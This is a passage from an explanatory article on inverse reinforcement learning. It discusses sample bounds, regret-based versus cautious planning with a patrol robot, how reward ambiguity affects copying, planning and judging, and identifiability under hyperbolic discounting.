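The guarantee is that, with high probability, the error exceeds this worst case by at most a chosen margin ε. It requires the true reward to be among the candidates, so a single false piece of feedback can invalidate it. The feedback can come from several environments with the same states and actions, but the method needs data from each of them. The bound on the number of recorded runs grows as

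SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²),

apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of the task. The number ξ measures how comfortably at least one reward satisfies all the feedback. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by 32, and halving ε multiplies it by 4. In the example with Alice, Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm exact values instead of recordings.

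The same principle can guide the patrol after the door opens. Suppose the only candidates are the true machine and the rival, and the robot has to choose between the two circuits. It should stay out of E, because keeping to the old circuit loses at most 3.32 − 2.36 = 0.97 (the values in the table are rounded), while taking the short circuit may lose 2.36.

The result depends on which candidates we admit. Lazzati and Metelli let the reward for each step be anything from 0 to 1, and no recording shows the reward in E. We can therefore add a third candidate that matches the true machine but also gives a reward of 1 for every step in E. Under this candidate, staying in E forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a robot that keeps to its old circuit loses 7.64. A robot that moves into E and stays there loses at most 3.32 under any of the three candidates, so the rule now sends the robot into E, even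 though nobody knows anything about that room.

This happens because a missed opportunity counts as a loss when calculating regret. Under a more cautious rule, the robot would choose the plan with the highest guaranteed value. The old circuit is worth 2.36 under all three candidates, while staying in E may be worth nothing, so the robot would continue its patrol. However, it would avoid E even if the designer had opened the room for it to use.

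### Copying, planning and judging

A learned reward can help a robot copy the expert, plan in new conditions or judge another system's behaviour. The same ambiguity affects each use differently.

Copying the expert is the least demanding use of the learned reward. In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, the loss in copying is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the copy. A perfect copy has no loss under any candidate reward, so the learner does not need to know which one is true. While the floor stays dry, the candidate that rewards dropped parcels is as good for copying as the true reward.

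A reward used to plan in new conditions has to be accurate about whatever has changed. But a planner can limit the harm from errors in the reward because it chooses where to go. For example, the patrol robot can stay out of room E until someone explains what the room is for.

A judge does not have that choice, because the system being judged may go anywhere. If another robot goes from A through E to D, the true machine gives this run 0 and the rival gives it 1. Lazzati and Metelli's rule gives a best estimate of 0.5 with a possible error of 0.5, which means the recordings do not show whether the correct value is 0 or 1.

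Even in the original environment, a learned reward can rank policies wrongly, because a strict expert's behaviour may show which policy is best but not how to rank the others. In the first grid, a penalty of 3.2 per grey cell leads to the right route. But suppose two robots take poor routes, one crossing two grey cells and the other crossing seven white ones. Their true penalties are 8 and 7, but their learned penalties are 6.4 and 7, so the learned reward ranks the worse robot higher.

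According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a soft expert's behaviour avoids this problem. Every reward that fits that behaviour ranks all policies correctly in the same environment, if the learner's model of the expert is right. But the ranking is correct only for averages over many runs. For example, using the redistributed parcel reward to score a single day's work would give the highest mark to a robot that dropped every parcel.

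When the expert is a person, even the aim of copying becomes doubtful. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents whose discounting does not follow γᵗ. Many behavioural studies suggest that people give a reward t steps away a weight closer to 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how impatient they are. In their example, k is 1, a gym membership costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefit is 30 one step after that. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

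−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so the person buys the membership. When the time comes to exercise, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a person who did not foresee this goes home instead.

A learner that assumed ordinary discounting, and that going home has zero reward, would have to infer that buying a membership has no cost. A robot that copied this person would buy memberships and never use them. A helper that planned for the person would have to decide whether to encourage the exercise or advise against the purchase. Skalse and Abate prove that, when people discount as this person does, their behaviour is not in general enough to identify the best policy.
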